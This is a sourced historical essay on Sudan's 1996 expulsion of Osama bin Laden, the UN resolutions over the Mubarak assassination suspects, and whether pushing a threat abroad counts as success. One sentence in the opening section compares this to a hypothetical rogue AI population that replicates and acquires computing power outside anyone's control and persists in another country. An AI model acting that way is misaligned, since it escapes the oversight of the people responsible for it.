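# Sudan's 1996 expulsion of Osama bin Laden, and whether displacing a threat counts as success

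## How Sudan came to host al-Qaeda's leader

In May 1996 Sudan expelled Osama bin Laden, the Saudi-born founder of the militant organization al-Qaeda, after he had lived there for about five years. The United States, Saudi Arabia and Egypt had wanted him out. He flew to Afghanistan and never stood trial. In August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, killing more than 200 people, and on 11 September 2001 it attacked the United States itself.

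The case raises a wider question about pressure on governments. A host state knowingly lets a person or group (the harbored actor) live or work on its territory while other states (the pursuing states) want that actor stopped or tried. Pressure on the host may lead to the actor's imprisonment, or it may lead to displacement, where the actor or its activity moves somewhere else. A haven is a territory where the actor can live, organize and raise money with little risk of arrest. Whether displacement counts as a success depends largely on what the actor had in the old haven and what it finds in the new one. The same question would arise if one country shut out a rogue AI population (copies of an AI system that run, obtain computing power and replicate without any person or company in control) and the copies carried on in another.

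### The government that invited him

General Omar al-Bashir and Hassan al-Turabi dominated Sudan after the 1989 coup. Bashir became president, while Turabi headed the National Islamic Front, the country's most powerful political party, and provided the new regime's ideology. According to *The Foundation of the New Terrorism*, a chapter of the US 9/11 Commission's report, Turabi never fully controlled Bashir, whose supporters gained ground over Turabi's as foreign pressure mounted.

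Turabi made the first approach in the fall of 1989, urging bin Laden, who was known for funding the Afghan war against the Soviet Union, to bring his whole organization to Sudan. Bin Laden agreed to help the government in its war against separatists in the south and to build some roads. In return, he could use Sudan as a base for business and for preparing jihad, here meaning armed struggle in the name of Islam. Bashir sent a formal letter of invitation in 1991.

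The Sudanese regime was inviting many radical Islamist groups to set up in the country, including al-Qaeda. Expert witnesses cited in *Owens v. Republic of Sudan* (2017), a D.C. Circuit appeal ruling in lawsuits by victims of the embassy bombings, gave several reasons for the policy. The groups offered the government leverage against its enemies at home and abroad, and they served Turabi's ambition to make Sudan a center of Islamic revolutionary thought. Bin Laden also had a reputation for great wealth, and Sudan wanted investment.

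The *Owens* findings are the most detailed account of what followed, but no one contested the plaintiffs' evidence at the hearing because Sudan did not attend. The appeals court asked only whether the trial judge had an adequate basis for his conclusions. The experts relied heavily on Jamal al-Fadl, a Sudanese member of al-Qaeda who had worked as a go-between with Sudanese intelligence and who defected after bin Laden caught him skimming about $110,000. Sudan had earlier filed statements from a former US ambassador and a former FBI agent saying that Sudan neither assisted al-Qaeda nor knew of its terrorist aims. The judges refused to weigh them because Sudan had probably broken the rules of the men's former agencies in obtaining them, and the plaintiffs had never been able to question the two men. Other evidence supports the broad picture of a close partnership, but individual details often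 rest on the word of a single witness.

Bin Laden had his own reasons to move. He had fallen out with the Saudi monarchy over its decision to admit American troops after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. The Saudis took away his passport, but he slipped out of the kingdom in April 1991, and by 1994 they had frozen his assets and revoked his citizenship. In Afghanistan, the factions that had beaten the Soviets were increasingly fighting each other. Bergen and Cruickshank (2011), in *Revisiting the Early Al Qaeda*, add that Middle Eastern governments were pressing Pakistan, where al-Qaeda had its offices, to expel Arab militants. That pressure contributed to al-Qaeda's move to Sudan.

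### What each side got

Bin Laden moved to Sudan in 1991, according to the 9/11 Commission, and his followers moved there in early 1992, according to Bergen and Cruickshank. He built a highway from Khartoum to Port Sudan on the Red Sea, helped pay for the war in the south, and appeared on television with Bashir and Turabi to celebrate finished projects. His companies employed thousands of people, most of them Sudanese.

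In exchange, the state gave al-Qaeda a kind of official standing. Its members carried copies of Bashir's letter, which got them past customs, immigration and the local police. According to the *Owens* experts, the government also issued them hundreds of passports, which helped those who could no longer travel safely on their home countries' papers. Al-Qaeda's businesses enjoyed tax privileges and customs exemptions, and nearly monopolized the export of several farm products. Fifteen to twenty uniformed soldiers guarded bin Laden and other members, and in 1994 Sudanese intelligence foiled an attempt to kill him in Khartoum.

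The 9/11 Commission's *Overview of the Enemy* (2004) traces a shipment of explosives that illustrates how closely bin Laden and the Sudanese government had come to work together. Bin Laden paid for the explosives. Sudan's Ministry of Defense brought them into the country, and one of bin Laden's companies stored them briefly. A company truck then carried them, under ministry invoices, to a ministry warehouse at Port Sudan. A boat bin Laden owned took them to Yemen, and they went overland from there into Saudi Arabia.

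Bin Laden was probably a disappointing investor. The commission's staff found that he received about $1 million a year from around 1970 until around 1994, not the $300 million inheritance he was widely believed to have. Most of his Sudanese businesses were small or not economically viable. Al-Qaeda got most of its money from a fundraising network it had built over time.

Sources disagree about how much training took place in Sudan. The *Owens* experts described camps on farms around the country, and the commission's staff also wrote of camps and weapons depots. Bergen and Cruickshank found no sign of a system as large as the one in Afghanistan. Al-Fadl spoke only of "refresher training", and bin Laden's later bodyguard placed al-Qaeda's African camps in Somalia. The Sudanese government also appears to have opposed camps on its soil. Most likely, some camps existed, but Sudan was mainly useful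 to al-Qaeda for documents, transport, cover for purchases and contact with other groups.

Bin Laden set up an "Islamic Army Shura" (a shura is a consultative council) for those contacts, in which al-Qaeda's leaders sat with those of militant groups from Egypt, Algeria, Libya and other countries. The 9/11 Commission saw it as the groundwork for a global terrorist network. Bergen and Cruickshank instead see the groups as partners and think bin Laden never coordinated an international campaign from Khartoum.

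### Al-Qaeda in 1995, and what Washington knew of it

Bin Laden and a small circle had founded al-Qaeda in Peshawar, Pakistan, in August 1988. By the mid-1990s it had a membership roll, an inner council, and committees for military affairs, finance, religious rulings, purchasing, security and propaganda. It was not large, since many recruits had gone home instead of following bin Laden to Sudan. Its operational role was mostly to supply money, training and weapons for attacks by allied groups.

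Al-Qaeda's aims had changed, however. Bergen and Cruickshank argue that its leaders first saw the United States as an enemy to attack during the Sudan years, after American troops had arrived in Saudi Arabia and then in Somalia. Al-Qaeda sent trainers to Somali militias who were fighting US forces. In late 1993 bin Laden sent an operative, Ali Mohamed, to Nairobi to photograph possible targets. Mohamed later told a US court that bin Laden studied the pictures in Khartoum and pointed to the spot at the American embassy where a suicide bomber could drive a truck. Preparation for the 1998 embassy bombings therefore began in Sudan, well before the expulsion.

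US officials recognised bin Laden as a financier but missed most of his wider role. In 1993 the CIA noted that he had paid to train some Egyptian militants in Sudan, and the State Department put him on a watchlist that might have stopped him from getting a visa. The State Department's annual terrorism review for 1995, which includes USIS's *Overview of State-Sponsored Terrorism*, described him as "a private financier of terrorism" who used Sudan to shelter, fund and train militants. The CIA's *Osama Bin Laden* (1996), an assessment dated 14 August, when he had been in Afghanistan for three months, was subtitled "Islamic Extremist Financier". According to the 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*, the CIA's Counterterrorist Center was still using much the same label in 1997.

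The label was accurate but incomplete. By May 1996 US intelligence had learned a lot about bin Laden's companies and how they supported militant groups. Al-Qaeda's structure, its intention to attack Americans and its part in earlier attacks became clear only later that year, after al-Fadl walked into a US embassy in Africa and began giving information. This matters for judging the expulsion because the officials who pressed for it thought they were dealing with a rich man who funded other people's violence, and separating him from his businesses probably looked like a gain in itself.

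Sudan's most serious formal problem with Washington began in August 1993, when the United States listed it as a state sponsor of terrorism, a designation that brings significant economic sanctions. The US State Department's *Country Reports on Terrorism 2015* (2016) attributes the decision to concern about Sudanese support for groups including the Palestinian organizations Abu Nidal Organization, Palestine Islamic Jihad and Hamas, and the Lebanese movement Hizballah. It does not name al-Qaeda among them, so bin Laden's departure alone could not remove the grounds for the listing.

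### The attempt on Mubarak

On 26 June 1995, gunmen attacked the motorcade of Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, in the Ethiopian capital, Addis Ababa. Mubarak had just arrived for a summit of the Organization of African Unity (OAU), the forerunner of the African Union. According to USIS's *Africa Overview*, Ethiopian forces killed five of the attackers and captured three. Mubarak survived because his limousine was bulletproof and a grenade launcher malfunctioned, according to the research blog Unredacted (2011). The blog also reports that the plotters had prepared for more than a year and had married local women.

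The State Department attributed the attack to al-Gama'at al-Islamiyya, an Egyptian militant group. Bergen and Cruickshank describe it as a joint operation with Egyptian Islamic Jihad, whose leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later became bin Laden's deputy. The 9/11 Commission concluded that Sudan had sheltered the would-be killers and that bin Laden had helped them.

Ethiopia and Egypt accused Sudan's security services of direct involvement in the 1995 attempt to assassinate President Mubarak, and the captured attackers said the same. The State Department said Sudan had provided travel documents, weapons and shelter for key planners, and Unredacted reports that Sudanese intelligence smuggled weapons into Sudan's embassy in Ethiopia. Sudan has always denied a role, according to the Sudan Tribune, but the same article reports that Turabi implicated two senior colleagues, Ali Osman Taha and Nafie Ali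 Nafie, in testimony. In an interview that appears in the Sudan Tribune's *On the 1995 attempted assassination of President Mubarak*, he also said that members of the security services had helped plan the attack. By then he had split from the ruling party and, according to the International Crisis Group, lost the influence he had in the 1990s, so he had a motive to blame his former colleagues. But his account matches what the captured attackers told the Ethiopians, and it is consistent with Bashir's removal of the head of the security services soon after the attack. It seems likely that people in those services helped, but it is much less clear whether Bashir knew beforehand.

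Three suspects remained out of Ethiopia's reach, apparently in Sudan. One was the operation's mastermind, who lived in Khartoum, and another was his assistant. The third had taken part in the attack and escaped to Sudan on the national airline, with a Sudanese passport. Ethiopia privately asked Sudan to extradite them, but Sudan answered that it could not find them. In September and December 1995, the OAU called on Sudan to extradite the men, a rare step against a member state.

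### Extradition, rendition and expulsion

In an extradition, one state legally hands a person over to another, usually under a treaty and on a criminal charge. Ethiopia's request was a clear example. The crime took place in Ethiopia, and when the UN Security Council took up the case, it based its demand on a 1964 extradition treaty between Ethiopia and Sudan.

A rendition also puts the person into another state's custody, but outside extradition procedure. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Diplomacy*, when extradition was unavailable, the United States at the time could ask the local government to help put the fugitive secretly on a plane to America or a third country for trial. Pakistan helped in this way in 1995 with Ramzi Yousef, whom US prosecutors wanted for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing.

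Both routes amount to surrender, because the actor ends up in the hands of a state that will hold or try them. In an expulsion, the host only makes the actor leave. This requires a destination, but no treaty, charge or government willing to run the trial, so expulsion is by far the easiest of the three to arrange. It also leaves the actor free.

Sudan faced two kinds of demand in the spring of 1996, and later accounts often confuse them. The United Nations wanted Sudan to surrender the three Mubarak suspects. The Security Council strengthened that demand in *Resolution 1054 (1996)* (1996), which it adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the part that allows it to impose measures binding on all member states. The *Report of the Secretary-General Pursuant to Security Council Resolution 1054 (1996)* (1996) gives the timetable. The threat of further sanctions that August, reported in MEES's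 *Security Council Threatens Sudan With Further Sanctions* (1996), again concerned the three Egyptians. None of the resolutions named bin Laden. Sudan discussed his departure separately with the United States and Saudi Arabia. The Washington Institute's *In the War against Terrorism, Where Goes Sudan?* (2001) observed that relations between Washington and Khartoum were warming fast by October 2001.

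| Date | UN strand: the three suspects | Bin Laden strand and other US measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | | Bin Laden moves to Sudan | 9/11 Commission |
| August 1993 | | The US lists Sudan as a state sponsor of terrorism | USIS |
| 26 June 1995 | Gunmen attack Mubarak in Addis Ababa | | USIS |
| September and December 1995 | The OAU calls on Sudan to extradite the three | | USIS |
| Late 1995 | | US agencies learn that Sudan and Saudi Arabia are discussing his expulsion | 9/11 Commission |
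| 31 January 1996 | Resolution 1044 calls for extradition to Ethiopia | | United Nations |
| February 1996 | | Sudanese officials begin asking the US how to ease the pressure | 9/11 Commission |
| 26 April 1996 | Resolution 1054 sets measures for 10 May unless Sudan complies | | United Nations |
| 19 May 1996 | | Bin Laden leaves for Afghanistan | 9/11 Commission |
| 16 August 1996 | The Council gives Sudan 90 days to extradite the three or face further sanctions | | MEES |
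| June 1998 | | A New York grand jury indicts bin Laden under seal | 9/11 Commission |
| 7 August 1998 | | Al-Qaeda bombs the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania | D.C. Circuit |
| 11 September 2001 | | Al-Qaeda attacks the United States | D.C. Circuit |
| October 2001 | | The US and Sudan draw closer | Washington Institute |

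## What the UN Security Council demanded and what Sudan did

Ethiopia took the Mubarak case to the UN Security Council in January 1996, after two appeals from the OAU had failed to produce the three suspects. The Council adopted three resolutions that year, each demanding that Sudan extradite the men to Ethiopia and stop supporting and sheltering terrorists, and it gradually increased the penalties. By mid-November Sudan had surrendered none of the suspects, but it had expelled bin Laden and many other foreigners, and it wanted the Council to count the expulsions as compliance.

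### From a request to a threatened flight ban

The UN Security Council first called upon Sudan to meet the OAU's requests "without further delay" in *Resolution 1044 (1996)*, adopted unanimously on 31 January 1996. The resolution attached no penalty and gave the Secretary-General 60 days to report back.

The Secretary-General's report of 11 March (document S/1996/179) followed his envoy's tour of Sudan, Ethiopia, Eritrea, Uganda, Egypt and Tunisia. In the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *3660th Meeting* (1996), held on 26 April, the British and Egyptian ambassadors summarized the report as concluding that Sudan had not complied with the extradition demand and that the neighbors the envoy visited accused it of supporting terrorism on their soil. Sudan's ambassador, Ali Yassin, objected that the envoy had seen only four of Sudan's ten neighbors and that one of the four had made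 no such accusation. This is a fair complaint about the second conclusion, especially as Eritrea and Uganda had both broken off relations with Khartoum, but it doesn't affect the first, since nobody claimed that Sudan had handed anyone over.

At that April meeting, the Council made its request binding by adopting *Security Council resolution 1054 (1996)* under Chapter VII. It declared Sudan's non-compliance a threat to international peace and ordered measures to begin on 10 May. All states had to cut the number and rank of staff at Sudanese embassies and consulates, control the movements of those who stayed, and restrict visits by Sudanese ministers, officials and soldiers. The Council also asked international organizations not to hold conferences in Sudan, and said it would review the case 60 days after the measures began. Thirteen members voted in favor, while China and Russia abstained.

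None of these measures restricted Sudan's trade, money or weapons. South Korea's ambassador, who voted for them, called them symbolic. Ethiopia had wanted an arms embargo and a ban on the international flights of Sudan Airways, which it accused of carrying terrorists and their weapons. Its ambassador told the Council that it had put expediency ahead of principle. The American ambassador, Edward Gnehm, doubted that such sanctions would change Sudan's behavior. Egypt seems to have been one of the main opponents of stronger sanctions, although its own president had been the target of the assassination attempt. Its ambassador said that Egypt had refused any measure that would hurt ordinary Sudanese or endanger Sudan's unity, and an arms embargo during a civil war might well have endangered that unity.

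Many governments did not report what they had done. By 10 July, the United Nations had heard from 40 of its 185 members, 15 of which had no Sudanese mission to reduce. By November, 63 had reported, according to the Secretary-General's last report of the year, *Rapport du Secrétaire général présenté en application de la résolution 1070 (1996)* (1996). The Council did not lift the measures until 2001.

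On 16 August the Council added a flight ban, again by thirteen votes with China and Russia abstaining. Under *Security Council resolution 1070 (1996)* (1996), every state would have to refuse takeoff, landing and overflight to aircraft registered in Sudan, or owned or operated by Sudan Airways or the Sudanese government. But the Council did not set a starting date. It would decide the date and the details of the ban 90 days later, in mid-November, unless it found before then that Sudan had complied.

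Gnehm told Sudan that there could be "no question of backtracking". But the resolution required a second decision to set a date for the flight ban, and the Council never made one, so the ban never took effect. Russia's ambassador said that the sponsors had given up an earlier plan for an automatic ban. That concession mattered because setting a date required nine votes and no veto from Russia or China. Some of the other thirteen members were also lukewarm. Indonesia wanted the ban to run for a fixed period and worried about relief flights inside Sudan, while France and Chile wanted to study the humanitarian effects before applying it.

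Sudan exploited those doubts. A few days before the deadline, its minister of state for external relations, Mustafa Osman Ismail, appealed to the Secretary-General in a letter that the Sudanese ambassador forwarded (Erwa, 1996, *Letter dated 11 November 1996 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan*). Ismail wrote that Sudan Airways was the only carrier of perishable vaccines and that grounding it would kill or permanently harm perhaps millions of children. That number is hard to believe, because foreign airlines could have kept flying to Khartoum and the United States had promised to keep relief moving. But Russia had asked for an assessment of the humanitarian effects before the August vote, and the Council had voted without one.

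### Two demands, and the one that expulsion could meet

In paragraph 1(a) of the April resolution, the Council demanded "immediate action to ensure extradition to Ethiopia for prosecution" of the three suspects. In 1(b) it told Sudan to stop assisting terrorist activities, stop giving "shelter and sanctuary to terrorist elements", and follow the UN and OAU charters in dealing with its neighbors.

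An expulsion could not satisfy 1(a), which concerned the trial of three particular men in Ethiopia. It could partly satisfy 1(b), because Sudan would no longer be sheltering the person it expelled. The Council had not specified where "terrorist elements" should go or who, if anyone, should hold them afterwards, so under 1(b) sending a man to another haven counted for as much as imprisoning him.

Bin Laden left Sudan on 19 May. Twelve days later, in *Letter dated 31 May 1996 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan*, Yassin (1996) presented the departure as a step "in full compliance" with the two resolutions. He described bin Laden as a foreign investor admitted under Sudan's investment laws, and said the government had asked him to leave because certain countries had doubts about his links. He did not say where bin Laden had gone. When Gnehm spoke in April, he had listed six organizations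 that Sudan was harboring, and neither bin Laden nor al-Qaeda was among them. Sudan was therefore claiming credit at the UN for a removal that Washington had sought in separate talks.

Yassin (1996) gave a fuller account in *Letter dated 24 June 1996 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan*. Yassin wrote that thirty-seven Egyptians had left and that Sudan had given Egypt a list of their names. All the "Afghan Arabs", Arab veterans of the war in Afghanistan, had also left, along with some Palestinians, and Yassin added that Sudan had no charges or evidence from any state against any of these people. If that was true, Sudan had no country to extradite them to, and expulsion was about as much as it could do. Yassin's account was difficult to check because, of those who had left, he named only bin Laden to the Council.

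Members gave Sudan a little credit for this in August. South Korea saw "some positive steps" under 1(b), and Britain had noted moves by Sudan to distance itself from some of the groups it had backed. Indonesia's ambassador praised Sudan's efforts to "extradite many possible perpetrators of terrorism", although the departures Sudan had reported since April were expulsions. Gnehm called the whole effort a "phony" public relations campaign. Nobody in the debate mentioned bin Laden by name.

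Sudan got no sanctions relief in return, because the April resolution kept the sanctions in place until Sudan had complied with all of paragraph 1. Its new ambassador, Elfatih Erwa, reasonably asked why the Council had not lifted at least some of them. The resolution made no provision for partial relief, so further expulsions could gain Sudan nothing at the UN while the three suspects were missing.

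### The August debate: could Sudan surrender men it did not have?

Erwa spoke first at the 16 August session, recorded in the UN Security Council's *3690th Meeting* (1996). He said Sudan condemned the attack on Mubarak, had reintroduced visas, and had expelled the foreigners who worried other states, "especially those called the Arab Afghans". He also said Sudan could not hand over the three suspects because it had searched for them and found no trace.

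Erwa had the most evidence about Mustafa Hamza, whom Sudan called the prime suspect. On 21 April, five days before the Council voted on sanctions, the Arabic newspaper *Al-Hayat* published an interview conducted with Hamza in the Afghan province of Konar. Two days later, the London network MBC showed a videotaped interview with him. Hamza said that Sudan had no part in the plot and that he had been in Afghanistan for eight months. Erwa told the Council that Afghanistan's foreign minister had since confirmed that Hamza was there.

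The minister had been more guarded than that. In his letter, annexed to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 2 July 1996 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan* (1996), he wrote that Hamza was not in territory under his government's control but that, "according to some reports", people had seen him in areas held by the Taliban, the Islamist movement then fighting that government. The minister could not inspect those areas and was relying on hearsay.

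Even so, Hamza probably was in Afghanistan by that spring. In April, Gnehm had spoken of Hamza's "recent arrival in Afghanistan from Sudan". Yassin cited a magazine report that Egypt had asked Pakistan to press the Taliban to help catch him, which suggests Egypt did not believe he was still in Khartoum.

The two sides mainly disagreed about how Hamza had got there. The United States accused Sudan of smuggling the suspects out. Egypt's ambassador offered more specific evidence, a 14 March report in a Khartoum newspaper that the three men would appear in another country and tell the press that Sudan was innocent. Hamza did so five weeks later. Yassin replied that the newspaper was privately owned and that its editor had refused to name his sources, but this hardly explains how the report was so accurate. Somebody in Khartoum was very likely in touch with the suspects or their organization,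 though the article does not show that it was the government.

Hamza's own dates do not help Sudan much either. Eight months before the interview would be August 1995, and Ethiopia's letter giving Sudan details of the suspects was dated 25 July. If he was telling the truth and came from Sudan, he reached Afghanistan within weeks of Ethiopia's request.

The evidence about the other two men was thinner. Sudan had given Ethiopia a landing card that one suspect received at Khartoum airport immediately after the attack, and Erwa was indignant that Ethiopia then used it as proof of Sudanese involvement. He said the man had a month to flee before Ethiopia sent any information about him, which is possible. But in April Yassin had cited a statement by the suspects' own group, al-Gama'at al-Islamiyya, that none of them had been in Sudan before, during or after the attack. The landing card shows that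 this statement was false, which is a reason to distrust Hamza's defense of Sudan too.

Erwa maintained that the third man did not exist. Ethiopia knew him only as Izat or Yasim and had supplied no photograph or real name, just a description of a thin, married Egyptian of about 34 who wore a metal-cased Casio watch and lived in the Amarat quarter of Khartoum. Erwa was right that no police force could have done much with that. His argument that the man did not exist was much weaker, because it relied on Hamza's claim that only two plotters had escaped, and Erwa himself conceded that a suspect's statements to the press might not be reliable.

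The case against Sudan also had gaps. Erwa said Sudan had asked for Interpol's help and for a joint search with Ethiopian and Egyptian officers, but had received no answer. Sudan had also invited the Council to send a fact-finding mission, but it did not send one. Ethiopia said it had evidence it could not reveal for security reasons. It was trying the three captured attackers in secret, and the Secretary-General's envoy had not been able to meet them. The Council's resolutions described the suspects as "sheltered in Sudan", although the Council never checked for itself where they were.

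### Whether a suspect's departure ended the host's duty

Britain's ambassador, Sir John Weston, was convinced that the Sudanese government knew where the men were. He said that if they were in Sudan, the government had to extradite them. If it had helped at least one of them to leave, "as may be the case", it still had to take immediate action to bring about his extradition, for example by providing the necessary evidence.

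The wording gives him some support. In January the Council asked Sudan to act "to extradite" the suspects. In April it changed this to action "to ensure extradition", which a state might do for a man outside its borders. Germany's representative read it that way at the April meeting, saying that Sudan could not escape its obligations by letting the suspects leave for other countries. Gnehm gave the same warning.

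Two of the members that voted for the April resolution read it narrowly. The French representative said Sudan had to work toward extradition only if the suspects were on its territory, and that asking for more would violate international extradition law. Indonesia's representative agreed. The resolution therefore passed while its supporters openly disagreed about what Sudan had to do about a suspect who had left the country. In August they repeated the demand without settling the question.

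The British reading makes better sense of the demand, at least where the host has helped the suspect to leave. Otherwise a state could evade any extradition request by helping the suspect go abroad. France was right that Sudan could not extradite a man from Afghanistan, but Weston's example did not require it to. Sudan could have handed over passport records, flight details, or the names of officials who had dealt with the suspects. Erwa promised to pass on all available information. About ten weeks later, Sudanese officials told a UN envoy that they could not establish whether the three suspects had been in the country at the time of the attack, or even at the time of Ethiopia's request. This was a weak effort from a government that had produced the landing card of one of the men.

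Weston then said Britain would not be satisfied until Sudan had secured the extradition, a demand his argument did not support. Hamza's extradition depended on whoever controlled his part of Afghanistan, and requiring Sudan to obtain it is very different from requiring Sudan to help. Gnehm offered a more workable standard that same afternoon, saying Sudan could avoid the flight ban by taking "meaningful and convincing steps to cooperate in tracking down the three suspects" and by ending its support for terrorist groups. Sudan could have met the first condition even if it no longer had the men, although Gnehm did not say who would judge whether the steps were convincing.

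Erwa also argued that if Sudan was responsible because the suspects had once lived there or passed through, then so was every other country on their route, including Ethiopia, which they had been entering and leaving for two years before the attack. The comparison fails because Sudan was accused of knowing whom it was sheltering, and nobody had suggested that Ethiopia knew. Without that knowledge, the case for holding Sudan responsible after the men left would have been very weak, and the governments that claimed to have proof that Sudan knew kept most of that proof secret.

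### Russia's objection

Sergei Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador and later its foreign minister, thought the Council was using the search for the suspects to isolate Sudan. He objected mainly to the demands. In April he had argued that there was no objective test for whether a country was living in friendly relations with its neighbors or respecting the UN Charter, so the Council could keep Sudan under sanctions for as long as it liked. In August he added that some of the demands went beyond Sudan's jurisdiction and real capacity, and that the flight ban would hit Sudanese airlines that nobody had accused of wrongdoing.

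He was largely right about paragraph 1(b). The Council did not say which groups counted as "terrorist elements", how many had to go, or what evidence would show that support had stopped. China had formally reserved its position on the same demand. But the vagueness probably helped Sudan as well as hurting it. With no list of names and no required destination, Khartoum could choose whom to remove, report that they had left, and claim it had complied.

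The criticism applies much less to 1(a). The Council had identified the crime, the number of suspects and the country that would try them, and its January resolution cited an existing treaty. Lavrov himself had called the extradition demand "understandable", provided that the men were still in Sudan. If they were, Sudan had everything it needed to comply. If they had left, he was right that Sudan could not hand them over, but Sudan still had to explain how they had gone.

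Lavrov wanted the Council to take up Interpol's proposals, get information about the secret trial in Addis Ababa, and ask the Secretary-General for specific ways of resolving the case. Any of these steps might have narrowed the dispute over the facts, but they would have put little pressure on a government that already said it was searching without success.

### What became of the three

The Secretary-General's July report (S/1996/541) only set out the Council's position and Sudan's. The Council had determined that the suspects were in Sudan, while Sudan said that it could find no trace of two of them and did not know who the third was. The Council had planned to judge Sudan "on the basis of the facts established by the Secretary-General", but he had established no facts about where the men were. Council members still treated the report as a finding against Sudan. Gnehm said that it made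 Sudan's refusal to comply "quite plain", and Poland's representative agreed with what he took to be its conclusion that Sudan had failed.

The Secretary-General made one more attempt before the November deadline. His special envoy, Lakhdar Brahimi, visited Sudan from 26 to 30 October and met Bashir and several ministers before going on to Cairo. The Sudanese told Brahimi that one of the suspects was certainly in Afghanistan, that there were signs another had gone to Kenya, and that the third had perhaps been killed. The last suggestion is hard to reconcile with Erwa's speech in August, in which he said the third man had been invented.

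Brahimi also heard again about the foreigners Sudan had asked to leave. Yassin had described bin Laden as an "Arab investor" in his June letter, but bin Laden was now included among the Arabs from Afghanistan.

In November 1996, the Secretary-General told the Council that the situation had not changed appreciably since July (*Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to Security Council resolution 1070 (1996)*, S/1996/940). No member state had sent him any information on whether Sudan was complying. In a letter of 11 November, Ismail repeated that none of the three suspects was in Sudan and offered to help pursue them abroad. Ethiopia still had none of them to put on trial. Hamza, the only one whose whereabouts anyone could name with some confidence, was apparently in Afghanistan, where bin Laden had also moved.

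The Jewish Virtual Library's *State Sponsors of Terrorism* states that Sudan ordered bin Laden out in May 1996 "following the passage of three critical UN Security Council resolutions" but failed to turn over the three fugitives. Sudan did fail to turn them over, but the explanation of bin Laden's expulsion confuses the two strands of pressure. It also gets the order of events wrong, since the Council had passed only two of the resolutions by May.

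## Why Sudan expelled bin Laden instead of surrendering him

In late 1995, before the Security Council had passed any of its resolutions on Sudan, US officials learned that Sudan and Saudi Arabia were discussing bin Laden's expulsion. Over the following months, the Saudis refused to take him back, the United States asked only that he leave Sudan, and no other country took him. Sudan later claimed it had offered him to the Americans, but the evidence for this is weak. It probably chose expulsion because Washington and Riyadh had asked for nothing more, and because surrendering him would have done Sudan more harm and required a country willing to take him, which it did not have.

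### Who wanted him out

Saudi Arabia had the oldest quarrel with bin Laden, who had run a propaganda campaign against the monarchy from Khartoum. American diplomats asked Sudan to expel him mainly because of that campaign, according to *The Osama Files*, a *Vanity Fair* article by David Rose reprinted by Somaliland Sun. The Saudis also dealt with Sudan directly. Evans (1996) reported in *World-wide hunt is on for terrorist leader* that bin Laden left after Bashir met King Fahd in Jeddah, but she did not say what the two men had agreed.

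Egypt's role is harder to trace. It had good reason to want bin Laden gone if it knew he had helped the men who tried to kill Mubarak. But its public complaints were mostly about Egyptian militants, and Egypt and Sudan no longer had ambassadors in each other's capitals. Some Egyptian pressure may have reached Khartoum through the Americans. Timothy Carney, the US ambassador to Sudan from 1995 to 1997, recalled in an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that he regularly visited Cairo to talk about Sudan with Omar Suleiman, the head of Egyptian intelligence.

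The Clinton administration reviewed its Sudan policy in the fall of 1995, and the White House set out to pressure and isolate the regime. A vocal part of Congress supported this, according to the endnotes to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report. On 7 February 1996 the United States withdrew its diplomats from Khartoum because it feared attacks on them. Carney moved to Nairobi and commuted to Sudan about once a month.

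He thought the danger was exaggerated, with some reason. In late January the CIA had formally withdrawn 140 reports from around 1993 after deciding that their source was a fabricator. The embassy had relied on those reports when it cut its staff. The embassy's closure alarmed the Sudanese and may have made them more eager to talk, but it also left Washington with fewer people in Sudan to judge whether the Sudanese meant what they said.

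### What Washington asked for

Sudanese officials began asking in February what they could do to ease the pressure. Bashir then sent Elfatih Erwa, who was a minister of state for defense before he went to the UN, to open a secret channel with the CIA. Erwa met two CIA officers at a hotel in Arlington, Virginia, about ten weeks before bin Laden left Sudan. Princeton University's *Government let bin Laden slip, Gellman says* (2002) summarizes a lecture in which the *Washington Post* reporter Barton Gellman described the channel.

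The Americans gave Sudan eight demands to test whether it would cooperate on terrorism. Only one concerned bin Laden, and it was for intelligence about his contacts in Sudan, according to the staff of the 9/11 Commission. The list did not include expelling him, let alone arresting him.

Carney was pressing for expulsion at the same time. He had encouraged the Sudanese to pursue the idea once Washington learned of their talks with the Saudis, and the 9/11 Commission found that his instructions went no further. The Clinton Library lists calls for bin Laden's expulsion among the main features of US dealings with Sudan in early 1996, and The Foreign Service Journal (2004) described the expulsion as a positive response to an American request. Carney said that Sudan had acted "at our behest". It's unclear why the eight demands omitted expulsion, but perhaps American officials thought Sudan was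 already moving toward it.

The two requests conflicted, because Sudan could report on bin Laden's contacts much more easily while he lived in Khartoum. Gutbi al-Mahdi, then Bashir's senior adviser and later his intelligence chief, told Rose that Sudan had made this argument, saying it did not object in principle to expelling bin Laden but had him under supervision in Khartoum and knew everything about him. Mansoor Ijaz, a Pakistani-American financier who later carried messages between Khartoum and Washington, gave a similar account in an article quoted in SourceWatch's *Mansoor Ijaz/Sudan*. He said Sudan had offered in February 1996 to extradite bin Laden to Saudi Arabia or, failing that, to "baby-sit" him in Sudan.

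Both men were speaking after September 2001, when Sudan's friends had an interest in recalling a warning that nobody had heeded. The argument was still good. Its weakness was that the people who would have watched bin Laden had been his protectors, so the Americans would have depended on reports from people with a lot to hide.

Washington's goal was modest. US officials wanted to cut bin Laden off from his business and militant contacts in Sudan, according to the Mail & Guardian's *US plan to arrest Bin Laden in 1996 fell apart* (2001), an AFP report on Gellman's work for the *Post*. But nobody seems to have worked out what he might do in a country where he needed fewer businesses.

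### The Saudi refusal

The one offer that both American investigators and Sudan's defenders agree Sudan made was to send bin Laden to Saudi Arabia. US officials knew of it by March 1996 at the latest. But the 9/11 Commission staff found that Sudan had also asked the Saudis to pardon him. The Saudis refused, and they did not want him back at all.

A pardon would have let bin Laden return to Saudi Arabia a free man. Sudan was therefore proposing to expel him to a chosen country, and the offer is little evidence that it was willing to see him imprisoned. In October 2001, however, some American officials told CNN (2001) that Sudan had been ready to turn him over if the Saudis would accept him and put him on trial. Sudan's terms may have changed during the talks, or the officials may have forgotten the pardon five years later. The Commission's version is probably more reliable, since its staff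 could check memories against government documents.

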